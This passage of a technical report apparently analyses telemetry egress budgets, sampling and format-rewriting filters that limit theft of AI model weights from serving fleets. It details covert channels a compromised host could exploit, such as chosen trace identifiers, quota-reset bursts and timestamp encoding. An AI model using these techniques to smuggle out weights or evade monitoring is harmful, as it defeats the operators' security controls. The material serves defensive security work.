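Enforcing a 1% sample cuts trace volume a hundredfold, but someone could still smuggle out compressed weights overnight in what remains. Cutting metrics to 86 MB also achieves little if a thousand times as much trace data still leaves. To bring traces down to 86 MB as well, the operator could send out only 8,640 a day, or one in 100,000. Zhang and colleagues report that some production systems already sample at about that rate. The other traces can stay in the inner store for anyone who needs them.

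Random sampling reduces covert capacity only in proportion to the share of records it drops. An intruder can't rely on any particular record getting out, but can add enough redundancy to make up for the losses. In a 1% sample, the trace and span identifiers could carry 1.5 GB a day instead of 152 GB, as much as ten of the 1,000 hosts could carry without sampling.

Tail sampling rules usually depend on what the host reports. If the collector keeps every trace with an error, a compromised host can get all its traces kept by reporting an error in each one. The gateway can supply more reliable evidence because it can measure how long each response took and check whether it arrived. The collector can then use that evidence to select a fixed number of traces each minute.

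Even if the format hides no data and the quota is strict, a host that chooses which requests to report can leak information through its selection. Choosing 1% of requests conveys about 0.08 bits per request, or 8.7 MB a day across the fleet. That is too slow to be a concern for model weights, but more than enough to leak passwords and keys.

### Who supplies the randomness

A sampler inside the boundary can still be manipulated if its decisions depend on numbers that the host chose. OpenTelemetry's current rules have this property. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* defines a 56-bit threshold, T, for a sampling probability p:

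T = (1 − p) × 2⁵⁶

Each trace has a 56-bit random number, R, normally the last seven bytes of its identifier. The sampler keeps the trace if R is at least the threshold, T. At a 1% sampling rate, it keeps traces with R in the top hundredth of the range.

The rule lets many programs make the same decision without communicating. Any trace that a 0.1% sampler keeps, a 1% sampler keeps too, so traces don't end up with pieces missing. This works well when all the programs cooperate, but a compromised host that creates its own identifiers can choose them all from the top hundredth of the range, and a sampler set to 1% will then keep every trace. The intruder gives up fewer than 7 of the identifier's 128 bits by doing this.

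Users may also be able to choose the number used for sampling, since programs reuse a trace identifier that arrives with a request. Under OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, a request can also carry an explicit random number, which samplers must not overwrite. If the gateway passes these fields on from the internet, an intruder's accomplice could mark particular requests for keeping. The gateway should discard the incoming fields and assign its own. Operators also have to set a sampling rate, because the default is to keep everything.

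Google's Dapper sampled traces a second time as its collectors gathered the data. The collector used a hash function, a formula that scrambles its input in a repeatable way, to convert each trace identifier to a number between 0 and 1, and kept the trace if the number fell below a set value. Engineers could change the volume of traces kept across the whole company by adjusting that one value, whereas changing the sampling rate in every running program was impractical.

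Hashing doesn't stop a host that knows the formula, because the host can test identifiers before using them. Adding a secret key that only the collector holds would prevent this. The collector would also have to reject repeated identifiers, or a host that learned one successful identifier could keep using it.

It is simpler to have the gateway assign the identifiers and the collector draw its own random number for each trace. The collector then has to store its decision until all the trace's spans have arrived. The sampling rate setting also needs protection, because anyone who can raise it from 1% to 100% can undo the reduction. The byte limit on the outgoing link should apply at any sampling rate.

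### Sampling records for inspection

Sampling can also help catch tampering, by picking out a few records for a careful check. Rinberg and colleagues calculated how many model responses an inspector would need to check, and the same arithmetic applies to telemetry. If a share p of the records is altered, the chance that n random records include at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of records are altered, checking 460 samples gives a 99% chance of catching at least one. The required sample size depends on the share of records altered and hardly at all on the total, so 460 is enough even for the example's 864 million requests a day. If only one record in 10,000 is altered, the inspector needs about 46,000 samples for the same chance.

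The calculation assumes that the intruder can neither predict nor influence which records the inspector will choose. Otherwise the intruder could leave those records alone and alter the rest. Head sampling violates this assumption because the host can read the sampling flag and know in advance which requests will be sampled. That doesn't matter much for reducing volume, since a host that knows which 1% of its traces will get out can still use only that 1%. For inspection, the choice has to be secret, and the inspector should make it after the host has sent the record.

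The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognizes every altered record in the sample. If the check catches only half of them, the required number of samples doubles to about 920. False alarms raise it further, because one flagged record may then not be enough to show tampering. Rinberg and colleagues calculated that finding at least 100 altered records takes 12,460 samples, with the same 1% share and 99% confidence. If the check wrongly flags one unaltered record in 1,000, that sample would include about 12 false alarms, few enough for the real cases to stand out.

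Sampling can't detect altered random identifiers, however many records are checked, because they look exactly like genuine ones. It works for values that another machine can confirm, such as a token count that the gateway also measured. With 1,000 checks a day, an intruder who alters 1% of the records would almost certainly be caught on the first day. One who alters a single record in a million would have an even chance of going undetected for nearly two years, but could use only a millionth of the field's capacity.

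## Setting and enforcing telemetry budgets

Merging and sampling reduce what a fleet needs to send. A byte limit on the outgoing link enforces that reduction even when an intruder controls the hosts. To choose the limit, an operator can decide how long a theft should take and calculate a daily budget from that.

### Working backward from a target time

Rearranging the formula for time to exfiltrate gives the budget:

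B = S / (c × T)

B is the number of gigabytes that may leave per day. As before, S is the size of the weights in gigabytes, c is the thief's compression factor and T is the time in days. The formula counts every outgoing byte as hidden data, so the budget holds whatever method the thief uses.

To make stealing 1 TB of weights take a year, the example fleet may send about 2.7 GB a day in total. That allows each host 2.7 MB a day, or 32 bytes per second, less than half a line of text. If the thief can compress the weights 16-fold, the budget falls to 171 MB a day for the fleet and 171 KB a day per host, or 2 bytes per second.

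After compression, metrics alone take up 86 MB per host per day, which is 31 times the larger budget and about 500 times the smaller one. Compressed logs and traces take up even more. A one-year target therefore rules out sending any raw stream from every host. Metrics merged across the fleet do fit, because they total 86 MB a day, about half of the smaller budget. The other half would hold roughly 8,500 uncompressed traces.

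Adam Karvonen's 2024 paper *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* proposes that a small language model screen outgoing data for anything that doesn't look like natural text. It makes a similar estimate to work out how much data could safely skip the filter. At 1 GB a day, stealing GPT-4's weights, which Karvonen assumed to be 2 TB, would take 2,000 days. At 100 MB a day it would take 20,000 days, so the operator could still let through a lot of harmless text that the filter wrongly flagged. Karvonen noted that compression would shorten these times. With 16-fold compression, they fall to 125 and 1,250 days. For the example's smaller model, a compressed theft at 1 GB a day would take 62 days.

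The developer has to set the telemetry budget together with the limit on responses. In the earlier estimate, an attacker could still hide 8.6 GB a day in responses that the developer checks by re-running a sample, enough for a theft in 116 days. Adding 2.7 GB of telemetry a day shortens that to 88 days, while adding 171 MB shortens it only to 113. Cutting telemetry further would barely delay the theft unless the developer also reduced how much data could be hidden in responses.

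### A shorter target backed by detection

An operator who expects to catch intruders quickly can choose a shorter target and allow more telemetry. The table gives the budget for the example deployment.

| Target | Fleet budget per day, uncompressed weights | Fleet budget per day, 16-fold compression | Per host per day, 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.7 GB | 171 MB | 171 KB |
| 90 days | 11 GB | 694 MB | 694 KB |
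| 30 days | 33 GB | 2.1 GB | 2.1 MB |
| 14 days | 71 GB | 4.5 GB | 4.5 MB |

Raw metrics total 86 GB a day, which exceeds every budget in the table. But the 2.1 GB budget for 30 days and 16-fold compression is enough for fleet-wide metrics, a small sample of traces and the results of engineers' searches.

A shorter target requires a higher daily chance of detection. Brown and colleagues calculate a thief's chance of finishing unnoticed as (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the chance of detection per day and T is the length of the theft in days. To hold the thief's chance to 5%, the defender needs a 0.8% chance per day of detecting a year-long theft, but 9.5% for a 30-day theft. At the 0.1% per day that Brown and colleagues assumed, even the year-long theft would succeed 69% of the time.

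Figures for ordinary companies suggest that a 9.5% daily chance of detection is demanding. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual review by Google's incident response business, reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11. If the chance of detection were the same every day, that median would mean about 4.8% a day. A thief who needed 30 days would then succeed 23% of the time, and one who needed 90 days about 1% of the time.

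That calculation is too optimistic for the defender, because the chance of detection varies between intruders. Mandiant found that espionage groups and insiders aimed for extreme persistence. Mandiant (2026) attributes much of the rise in the median to intruders who stay hidden for long periods, often on devices at the network's edge that lack standard monitoring. These intruders are the most likely to want model weights. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that their model leaves out how a thief's level of activity affects detection. A tight cap forces the thief to work slowly, which may make the theft harder to notice.

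Detection can be much faster when a trusted machine can recompute the right answer. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* reports tests in which a verifier re-ran model responses and looked for a pattern of mismatches. It caught a thief who couldn't see the random seed behind each response after checking a median of 6 to 14 responses, depending on the model. If the verifier re-ran one response in 1,000, a host in the example would produce 14 checked responses in about 23 minutes. A thief who knew the seed could be much harder to catch, and on one of the four models escaped detection at every leak rate tested. Nobody can run an equivalent test on a random identifier or a nanosecond timestamp, so meeting a short time target for telemetry depends on catching the intruder some other way.

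The calculations below use a budget of 2 GB a day, which is a reasonable compromise for the example deployment. At that rate, a thief would need 500 days to copy out the uncompressed weights, or 31 days with 16-fold compression.

### Host limits and fleet totals

Dividing 2 GB evenly gives each of the 1,000 hosts 2 MB a day. A limit on each host isn't enough, because the total grows with the fleet. If the operator expands to 5,000 hosts without changing the limit, the fleet can send 10 GB a day, and stealing the weights takes 100 days instead of 500. Generous host limits also raise the total. If any host can send 20 MB on a bad day, 1,000 compromised hosts can send 20 GB a day, which is enough to steal the compressed weights in about three days.

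A fleet-wide cap without per-host limits still limits how much data can be stolen, but one compromised or malfunctioning host could use all 2 GB. Engineers would then stop receiving telemetry from the other 999.

Using both limits solves each problem. With 20 MB per host inside a total of 2 GB, a busy host can send ten times its average share, but an intruder who controls only one host would need 137 years to send out the uncompressed weights. The total has to cover every site that holds the same weights, because a thief can combine pieces from several sites. If three data centers each had their own 2 GB total, a thief could take the weights in 167 days.

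### The token bucket

A budget of 2 GB a day averages 23 KB per second, but enforcing that average as a fixed limit every second would be awkward because telemetry arrives unevenly. Network engineers usually handle this with a token bucket, whose tokens are permissions to send data, unrelated to language model tokens. Sending a byte uses up one token. New tokens are added at a steady rate until the bucket is full, and the sender has to wait when it is empty.

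*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, proves that a sender who starts with a full bucket can never send more than this in a time t:

bytes sent ≤ b + r × t

Here r is the fill rate and b is the size of the bucket. Suppose the outgoing link has r set to 23 KB per second and b to 200 MB. A fault begins, and the collector has 500 KB of error records to send every second. The bucket empties in about seven minutes, after which the collector can send only 23 KB per second. In the first hour it can send at most 283 MB. If the collector then stopped sending, the bucket would take 2.4 hours to refill. With normal traffic using 70% of the fill rate, refilling takes eight hours, so the collector could send only a smaller burst if a second fault occurred the same afternoon.

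The bucket weakens security only slightly. Over a year, the fill rate allows 730 GB and the initial burst adds 0.2 GB. Unused allowance can't build up beyond one bucket, so a thief can't send a month's worth of data at once after a quiet month.

However, buckets on individual hosts add up. The textbook shows that N senders, each with rate r and bucket b, can together send at a rate of N × r with a burst of N × b. If each host has a 10 MB bucket, the fleet can send 10 GB at once, or five days of its budget. Network engineers often plan for less because independent senders rarely burst at the same moment, but hosts aren't independent when the fleet is compromised or when they all fail for the same reason.

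A parent bucket fixes this by requiring each byte to have a token from both the host's bucket and the fleet's. Operators should check that their software enforces the parent's limit. According to the textbook, Linux's hierarchical token bucket (HTB) limits traffic only at the lowest level of the hierarchy. If an operator set the fleet total as the parent's limit, the hosts could still exceed it together.

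### Long-window totals

A token bucket limits the average rate, but staff can change its settings, and a restart may refill it. A separate running total of output over the past 30 or 365 days reveals the extra output in either case. In a forum discussion of egress limits, Rinberg similarly suggested allowing bursts above the normal rate while enforcing a hard cap over a longer period, such as a day. A day is too short a period for protecting model weights, because a thief can accumulate data from one day to the next.

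Brown and colleagues studied a way to make old fragments useless, in which the developer periodically transforms the weights so that the model behaves identically but pieces copied at different times don't fit together. They found that an attacker could largely undo the transformation for a single layer with a standard matrix calculation and a little retraining. Recovering a whole model at once seemed much harder. Until someone shows that the defense works against a determined attacker, the running total should still include old fragments.

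The quota window should roll forward continuously rather than reset at a fixed time. Datadog's *Quota Processor* describes a daily quota in the monitoring company's log-processing software that resets at midnight UTC. A sender could use a full quota just before midnight and another just after, so a 2 GB quota allows 4 GB within a few minutes. The yearly total stays the same, but anyone who sizes a response plan around "2 GB a day" should know that such a burst is possible.

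### Dividing the budget among streams

The table shows one way to divide 2 GB a day, in order of priority. The metrics share assumes compressed samples. The other shares use estimated sizes before compression, so they could hold more records if those were compressed.

| Stream | Share per day | What it would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Security records | 300 MB | Alerts and the most important audit records |
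| Fleet-wide metrics | 90 MB | All merged metrics, every 15 seconds |
| Error records | 300 MB | 100,000 records of 3,000 bytes |
| Search results | 600 MB | 20,000 searches returning 100 lines each |
| Sampled traces | 400 MB | 40,000 complete traces |
| Reserve | 310 MB | Exceptions and unplanned needs |

When the link is busy, high-priority records go first and traces wait. A trusted machine inside the boundary has to assign the priority. If hosts label their own records, a compromised host can mark everything as urgent and crowd out the alerts that might expose it. Each class of record also needs a limit, so that a flood of errors can't take up the space needed for security records.

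Some products let streams share unused quota. *Quota Rules*, documentation from another monitoring company, Coralogix, describes a daily quota that customers divide by type of data, leaving any unassigned part as a common pool. Sharing doesn't reduce the time a theft would take, because the budget already counts every byte as hidden data, but it makes unusual traffic harder to spot. For example, if traces rose from their normal 400 MB a day to 900 MB, the pool could absorb an excess that a fixed share would have blocked and flagged.

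### Counting bytes on the wire

The limit should apply to everything that crosses the cable, including packet headers, encryption overhead and retries. A meter that counts only log text misses all of these, and a compromised host has some control over each.

Packet headers matter more as budgets shrink. According to *tc-tbf(8)*, the manual page for Linux's token bucket filter, no Ethernet packet takes up less than 64 bytes. A host that used its 2 MB a day on packets of that size could send one every 2.8 seconds. With typical internet headers, each packet would have room for about 6 bytes of content, or 190 KB a day. In full-size packets, the same 2 MB would carry 1.9 MB of content. Hosts and collectors on a tight budget should therefore gather records into large batches. The operator also has to set the 64-byte minimum in the Linux filter, which by default counts small packets as smaller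 than they are.

Retries can use up a budget without delivering anything. *Grafana cloud otlp ingestion rate limits*, a 2024 post on a monitoring company's user forum, describes a service refusing a customer's batch of traces, which it counted as 1.85 MB, for exceeding a rate limit. The customer's collector logged that it would try again. If the batch traveled uncompressed, a single attempt would use nearly all of one host's 2 MB for the day. The service would count nothing as accepted, even though the data had already left. A retry can also contain different bytes from the first attempt, so a thief could use each one to send out new data.

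### When a stream exceeds its budget

According to the textbook, a network can delay excess packets, drop them, or mark them and send them anyway. Marking doesn't help enforce an egress cap, because the marked bytes still leave. For telemetry, the practical choices are to drop the excess, summarize it, hold it inside the boundary, or stop serving requests.

Dropping data is simple and keeps output under the cap. It does little harm to counters, but a lost error record may have been the only one that explained a fault. The collector should at least send out a count of what it dropped.

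Summarizing, for example by deduplicating repeated errors, loses less information. It is the best default for most streams because the summary stays about the same size however bad the fault becomes.

Holding records on local disk is cheap. A host in the example writes 11.3 GB of logs, traces and metrics a day, so a 1 TB drive would hold nearly three months of them. But the host could never send out the backlog. Even with 20-fold compression of the logs and traces, sending one day's records at 2 MB a day would take most of a year, so engineers would have to search them on the host. An intruder who compromises the host can also delete the records, so the inner store is a better place for them.

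Stopping the whole service is the strictest option. The operator might want it where no model may run unmonitored, but it lets an intruder or an ordinary bug shut down the service by writing too many logs. Stopping only the host that exceeds its limit makes more sense. Taking one of 1,000 hosts out of service reduces capacity by 0.1% and may remove the intruder's foothold. A faulty software release could push every host over its limit at once, so the automatic rule should stop after removing perhaps 20 hosts and call an engineer.

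### Outages and automatic increases

Telemetry peaks during failures, when engineers need it most. In the earlier example, 5% of requests failed and their error records added 130 GB a day. At that rate, the whole 2 GB budget lasts 22 minutes. If the operator uses a daily quota and the fault starts just after midnight, engineers outside the boundary could receive no more telemetry until the next day.

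Raising the cap automatically when errors rise is a bad idea, because an intruder who controls a host can cause errors at will or report errors that never happened. A rule that allows ten times the normal rate during a failure would let the intruder send 20 GB a day by keeping the failure going. At that rate, compressed weights would be out in about three days.

Most of the conflict disappears if the volume of data engineers need doesn't grow with the failure. Deduplicating errors on each host reduces them to 4.3 GB a day, which is still over budget. Merging them at the collector and sending one copy per minute for the whole fleet reduces them to 4.3 MB a day, and engineers can search the inner store for the details. The operator can also let errors use the traces' share of the budget during an outage, or use the bucket's burst allowance, since neither raises the total.

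Sometimes a person has to make an exception to the telemetry budget. A new kind of fault may produce thousands of different errors that no rule can merge, or an engineer may need complete traces that exist only inside the server.

### Exceptions

An exception should specify the stream, the hosts, the number of bytes and the end time, and the limiting device should restore the normal cap automatically when the exception expires. Two people should approve it, ideally one from the team running the service and one from security. Anthropic already requires two-party authorization for access to model weights, and a draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for dual authorization of critical operations involving protected models. The same rule should apply to an exception because it lets more data out of the network that holds the weights.

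Every exception has to count toward the long-window total, even if two honest people approved it. An intruder who causes a real outage can get an exception approved for good reasons and hide data in the extra bytes.

If engineers need 20 GB of full traces to diagnose an outage, they use ten days of the fleet's budget. The reserve in the table above adds up to 113 GB a year, enough to cover five such exceptions. If the operator didn't count them and granted one a week, they would total 1,040 GB a year, slightly more than the size of the weights.

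With 16-fold compression, a thief needs only 62.5 GB, and a single 20 GB exception could hold about a third of that. Engineers should therefore request only as much data as they need. A hundred well-chosen traces take up about 1 MB, and working on the rest inside the boundary uses none of the budget. Carrying a large file out on an encrypted disk avoids the network limit, but its bytes should still count toward the total.

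### What current collectors offer

Most limits in today's telemetry software exist to control bills or keep the software from crashing. They help keep healthy hosts within a budget, but each has gaps as protection against a compromised host.

Datadog's quota can count bytes, and when a stream reaches its limit, the operator can drop further logs, keep sending them, or divert them to cloud storage. If that storage is outside the boundary, diverted logs still cross it. The quota can also apply separately to each value of a field, such as the service name. If hosts fill in that field, a compromised host could invent new names and get a fresh quota for each. The "Ignore when missing" option exempts logs that lack the field.

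Several copies of the program, called workers, share one quota but compare their counts only a few times a minute. Datadog warns that they can exceed the quota between comparisons. The excess is small for ordinary logs. But if 1,000 hosts each sent data through the workers at 1 gigabit per second, they could send 2.5 TB in the 20 seconds between comparisons, more than two copies of the example's weights. Real collectors would probably become overloaded well before that, but an operator shouldn't rely on it.

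Datadog's *Throttle Processor* describes a companion feature that limits the number of logs over shorter periods. Each worker applies the limit separately, so adding workers raises the total. Workers keep their counts only in memory, so redeploying a worker resets its count. Elastic's *Rate limit the flow of events* describes a similar tool that drops events above a set number per second, minute or hour. Both tools limit the number of events rather than bytes, so the volume they let through depends on event size. At 10,000 events a minute, 200-byte events total 2.9 GB a day and 10,000-byte events total 144 GB.

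The memory limiter in OpenTelemetry's collector protects the collector from running out of memory but does not limit what it sends out. According to OpenTelemetry's *Memory Limiter Processor* (2025), it refuses new data when memory is running short and relies on the sender to try again later.

| Tool | What it limits | What happens at the limit | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog quota | Events or bytes per day | Drops, keeps or diverts logs | Workers can overshoot between comparisons |
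| Datadog throttle | Events in a chosen period | Drops logs | Redeploying resets the count |
| Elastic rate limit | Events per second, minute or hour | Drops events | Doesn't count bytes |
| OpenTelemetry memory limiter | The collector's memory | Refuses data until memory is free | Doesn't limit outgoing data |
| Linux token bucket filter | Bytes per second | Queues packets, then drops them | An intruder with control of the machine can remove it |

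Typical settings are also far too high for this purpose. Datadog suggests, in one example, a daily quota of 50 GB for a single team's logs. That is 25 times the example fleet's entire budget and would let 1 TB out in 20 days.

Even with better settings, these tools can't enforce a budget when they run on a serving host, because an intruder who controls the host can change the configuration, stop the program or send data around it. A collector on a separate machine is safer, but an intruder could exploit a flaw in its software, as with the aggregator.

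Operators should therefore rely on a limit enforced by a simple device between the collector and the outside, like the hardware limits in the SL5 draft. Rinberg argued that one advantage of egress limits is that they are easy to check, because the code should take fewer than 200 lines, or the limit might just be the width of a wire. For example, a serial cable running at 115,200 bits per second, a common setting, carries about 995 MB a day, almost exactly Karvonen's allowance. An intruder who controls the hosts or the collector can't make it carry more, as long as the equipment at the outer end reads only at that speed. The cable can't carry bursts either, so the collector has to queue records and send the most important ones first.

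The operator should also test the limit. The NIST control behind the SL5 draft's bandwidth cap calls for regular exfiltration tests. For telemetry, staff could have a test host send random bytes at ten times its allowance and count how many arrive outside. They should repeat the test after restarting the device, and again while an exception is in force.

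## Fixed formats and independent checks

A device that only counts bytes has to treat every outgoing byte as hidden data. An operator can reduce how much data each byte can hide by adding a filter that accepts only records in a fixed format and rewrites each one from scratch. Stealing data through the same amount of telemetry then takes longer.

The filter runs on its own machine between the serving hosts and the collector that sends telemetry out. The hosts can send full records to the inner store over a separate path, so only engineers working outside the boundary lose the details the filter removes.

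### Rewriting every record

Defense and intelligence agencies have long used similar filters, called cross-domain guards, to pass data between networks of different secrecy. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) gives fixed-format messages between government and military systems as a common use. NCSC's newer guidance describes the work as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. A pipeline for telemetry could have five steps:

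1. End the host's connection at the filter, so that none of the host's own packets travel further.
2. Compare the record with a schema, which lists the permitted fields and the values each may take.
3. Copy the permitted values into memory and discard the original record.
4. Write a new record from those values in one fixed layout.
5. Sort the new records and pass them on in batches at fixed times.

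Most of these steps have a counterpart in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue that the SL5 draft supplements. One control calls for formats that restrict both structure and content, for example by limiting text to letters and digits. That limit is too weak here, because a 200-character field of letters and digits can still carry 1,191 bits, compared with 1,314 for any printable text. Another control calls for reading data into an internal format and regenerating it, which NIST considers one of the most effective ways to stop large classes of exfiltration.

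Regenerating a record removes data that checking alone would miss. In JSON, a common text format for logs, fields can appear in any order. Eight fields have 40,320 possible orders, so the order can carry 15 bits even if every value is correct. A filter that checked a record and forwarded the original would let those bits through, along with any in the spacing or the host's number formatting.

When a record fails the check, NIST says the filter can block it, strip out the offending part, modify it or quarantine it. For telemetry, the filter can send a standard "invalid record" message and quarantine the original in the inner store. On a healthy host, an invalid record usually means a software bug, so engineers will want to know how many each host produces.

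### One record before and after

The table shows a log record that a host writes at the end of each request. All capacities are estimates.

| Field | Accepted before | Bits | Accepted after | Bits | What engineers outside lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Any 200 printable characters | 1,314 | One of 500 templates | 9.0 | Details such as the amount of memory requested |
| Request identifier | Any 128-bit number | 128 | The gateway's number | 0 | Nothing |
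| Queue time | Any 64-bit number | 64 | One of 16 ranges | 4.0 | Differences within a range |
| GPU temperature | Any 64-bit number | 64 | 30 to 90 degrees in steps of 5 | 3.7 | Small changes |
| Time | Any nanosecond within one second | 30 | The filter's own clock | 0 | Exact time on the host |
| Customer | One million labels | 20 | The gateway's label | 0 | Nothing |
| Host name | 1,000 names | 10 | Known from the connection | 0 | Nothing |
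| Severity | Eight levels | 3 | Set by the template | 0 | Severity that varies within a template |
| **Total** | | **1,633** | | **16.7** | |

After filtering, there are 500 × 13 × 16 = 104,000 possible records, so each record can carry at most about 16.7 bits. With one record for each of the example's 864 million daily requests, the covert capacity falls from 176 GB a day to 1.8 GB. Stealing 1 TB of weights through these records would take 556 days instead of 5.7, or 35 days instead of 8.5 hours with 16-fold compression.

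Replacing the free text accounts for about 80% of the reduction and also does the most harm to diagnosis. Operators can restore some of the detail with only a few more bits. For example, a template for memory errors could include one of eight size ranges, which adds three bits.

Rounding helps much less once a field has sensible limits, because halving the precision removes only one bit per value. Recording temperatures in steps of five degrees instead of one removes 2.2 bits per reading. It therefore makes sense to deal with text and identifiers first and keep measurements precise enough to be useful.

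The host must report on every request, because otherwise it could hide data in the request identifiers by choosing which requests to report on. If the host sends no record for a request, the filter writes a "missing" record. The filter sorts the records by request number, and the gateway outside already has the same list of numbers, so they don't need to cross the boundary. Without them, each record fits in 3 bytes.

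Even at that size, a full day of records takes up 2.6 GB, more than the fleet's 2 GB budget. The gateway could instead pick 1% of requests at random after they finish, and the filter could report only on those. These records would take up 26 MB a day, and the operator can lower the stream's byte limit to match. An intruder who then took over the filter and used the full limit would need more than 100 years to send out 1 TB, or 6.6 years with compression.

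### A quota on rare messages

Most requests finish normally, so most records should use the same template. The filter can enforce this with a quota, such as allowing at most 5% of a host's records to use any of the other 499 templates. The message field can then carry at most this much per record, on average:

0.29 + 0.05 × log₂499 ≈ 0.73 bits

The 0.29 bits come from the choice of which records are abnormal, and the rest from the choice of template for each. Without the quota, the message could carry 9 bits. Across the fleet, the quota cuts the field's capacity from 968 MB to 79 MB a day.

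Engineers get less information during an outage because of the quota. If 20% of requests fail, the filter can give the cause for only a quarter of the failures and has to report the rest as a total. A total and a large sample of causes should be enough to start an investigation, and the inner store has the other records.

NIST's control on preventing exfiltration, SC-7(10), lists a related technique called traffic profile analysis, which looks for departures from the expected volume and types of traffic. A quota turns the expected profile into a limit, so it works even if nobody is monitoring the traffic.

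### Traces, order and timing

Traces need different treatment because the host creates most of their identifiers. In the example, each trace has 20 spans with 64-bit identifiers, or 1,280 bits in total. The filter can replace these identifiers with the numbers 1 to 20 and keep a table in the inner store that links them to the originals.

The links between spans can still carry data. If each span can name any earlier span as its parent, the links can carry about 57 bits per trace. Serving software tends to follow the same few paths, so the filter could accept only 100 known arrangements, which carry 6.6 bits. Unusual arrangements would appear only as "other," and engineers would have to look them up inside.

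Timestamps still leave the most room for hidden data. Replacing each span's start and end times with one of 16 duration ranges cuts that room from 60 bits to 4, but a 10% slowdown might then be invisible from outside. The 2 GB budget had room for 40,000 traces a day, whose identifiers and timestamps could carry 13 MB of hidden data before filtering and about 435 KB afterward.

In the example, the order of the log lines could carry 28 GB of data a day. Sorting the records by the gateway's request numbers removes that capacity. Engineers no longer see the original order, but the inner store still has it.

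Sending batches at fixed times has a smaller effect. If the filter sends a batch of up to 10,000 records every 15 seconds, the number of records can carry 13 bits per batch, or less than 10 KB a day. Padding every batch to the same size would remove this channel too, but it would use up bytes and do almost nothing to protect weights. It might be worthwhile for protecting keys, because the record counts could leak a 64-bit key in about 75 seconds.

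### Comparing reports with outside evidence

A false but plausible value passes every format check. A host can report a queue time of two seconds when the request never waited, and the filter will accept it. Detecting a false report like this requires evidence that the host doesn't control.

The gateway is the best source, since it can already count requests and measure the length and timing of each response. From these figures the filter can apply three rules:

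- The number of records from a host must equal the number of requests the gateway sent it.
- The reported response length must match what the gateway delivered.
- The reported queue time can't be longer than the gateway's wait for the first token.

The third rule narrows the possible values of a field but doesn't confirm the one the host reports. If the first token arrived quickly enough to rule out 12 of the 16 ranges, the host can still choose among four, so the field's capacity drops from four bits to two. Where the gateway has its own exact measurement, engineers should use that and drop the host's.

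Hidden reasoning limits what the gateway can confirm, because the gateway has access only to outgoing text. If a host reports a reasoning token count of up to 100,000, that number can carry 16.6 bits. Rounding it to the nearest thousand reduces this to about 6.7 bits.

Power meters in the racks give independent evidence about the hardware, but checking a host's reports against them removes little covert capacity. Suppose a host has eight GPUs and reports the power draw of each in whole watts, up to 1,000. The eight readings can carry 80 bits. Requiring their sum to be within 50 watts of the meter's reading removes only about 4 of those bits at half load. Sending the meter's reading instead of the eight GPU readings removes all 80, but engineers outside can no longer see which GPU is drawing too much.

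Power and network readings are more useful for catching a host that is doing unreported work. A host needs investigating if it reports being idle while drawing full power, or if it sends more data through its network switch than its responses and telemetry account for.

Hosts that run the same model and share the same stream of requests should also report similar figures. If 999 of them report delays on 2% of requests and one reports 30%, either its hardware is failing or its reports are false. But this comparison depends on most hosts reporting accurately. An intruder who controls the whole fleet can change every host's figures together, so the filter should also compare them with the previous week's.

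### Detecting hidden data in similar traffic

SC-7(10) also lists monitoring for steganography, which is hiding data inside ordinary-looking data. Like telemetry, DNS lookups are routine and hard to block, and intruders can hide stolen data in the names a machine looks up, as the SolarWinds backdoor did.

Detectors can score almost perfectly in laboratory tests. In *UFU-Do53-EXF and UFU-DoH-EXF*, Borges and Miani (2026) built one dataset of ordinary DNS traffic and one of encrypted DNS traffic, then trained standard classifiers on each. On ordinary DNS, the best classifier missed 2 of 107,778 malicious samples and raised no false alarms on 962,436 harmless ones. On encrypted DNS, the two best classifiers each missed 2 of 6,029 malicious samples and raised one false alarm on 198,423 harmless ones.

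Even error rates this low would be a problem across a serving fleet. If a detector checked one record for each of the example's requests, one false alarm in 198,423 would mean more than 4,000 a day. Zero false alarms in 962,436 samples is still statistically compatible with about 2,700 a day.

The results would probably also be worse on another network, because the training and test samples came from the same laboratory captures and all the malicious traffic over ordinary DNS came from one tool. Borges and Miani therefore treated the scores as a first check of the datasets, not as proof that the classifiers would work elsewhere.

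Ozery, Nadler and Shabtai (2023) describe a more realistic test in *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention*. They added simulated thefts to real DNS queries from about 115,000 machines and measured how slow a leak their method could detect. The method estimates how much distinct information goes to each internet domain and raises an alert when the estimate exceeds a threshold. The table applies their thresholds to the example fleet, assuming a similar method would work equally well on each host's telemetry.

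| False alarm setting | Slowest detectable leak per machine | Total from 1,000 hosts just below the threshold | Time for 1 TB with 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of machines | 0.7 bytes per second | 60 MB per day | 2.8 years |
| 0.1% | 5 bytes per second | 432 MB per day | 145 days |
| 0.01% | 65 bytes per second | 5.6 GB per day | 11 days |
| 0.001% | 275 bytes per second | 24 GB per day | 2.6 days |

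A budget of 2 GB a day averages 23 bytes per second per host. That is below the thresholds of the two settings that are strictest against false alarms, so they would never catch a thief who spread the theft evenly across the fleet. The 0.1% setting could help. In the six-day test, it wrongly flagged about one machine in 1,000, few enough for a security team to investigate easily.

Many of the false alarms came from security products. With a threshold of 250 bytes per second, the method flagged ten domains in a week of traffic from 753 organizations. Six belonged to security companies, whose software puts file fingerprints and version numbers in DNS lookups. A detector for telemetry would have the same problem, because telemetry normally contains random identifiers and hashes.

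In a separate test on unlabeled real traffic, the method raised 17 alerts. Ozery and colleagues judged two of them correct, including one for a simulated attack from a company that tests its customers' defenses.

The paper also describes an older method that can detect leaks of 0.11 bytes per second but may take up to six hours. That delay is a serious drawback when the secret is a list of credit card numbers. But a thief stealing model weights under a 2 GB daily cap could send only 500 MB in six hours, less than 1% of the compressed model.

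### Limits that don't depend on detection

All these detectors work only if hidden data looks different from ordinary data, and a careful intruder can choose values that look ordinary. A bound on capacity still holds in that case because it doesn't depend on recognizing an attack.

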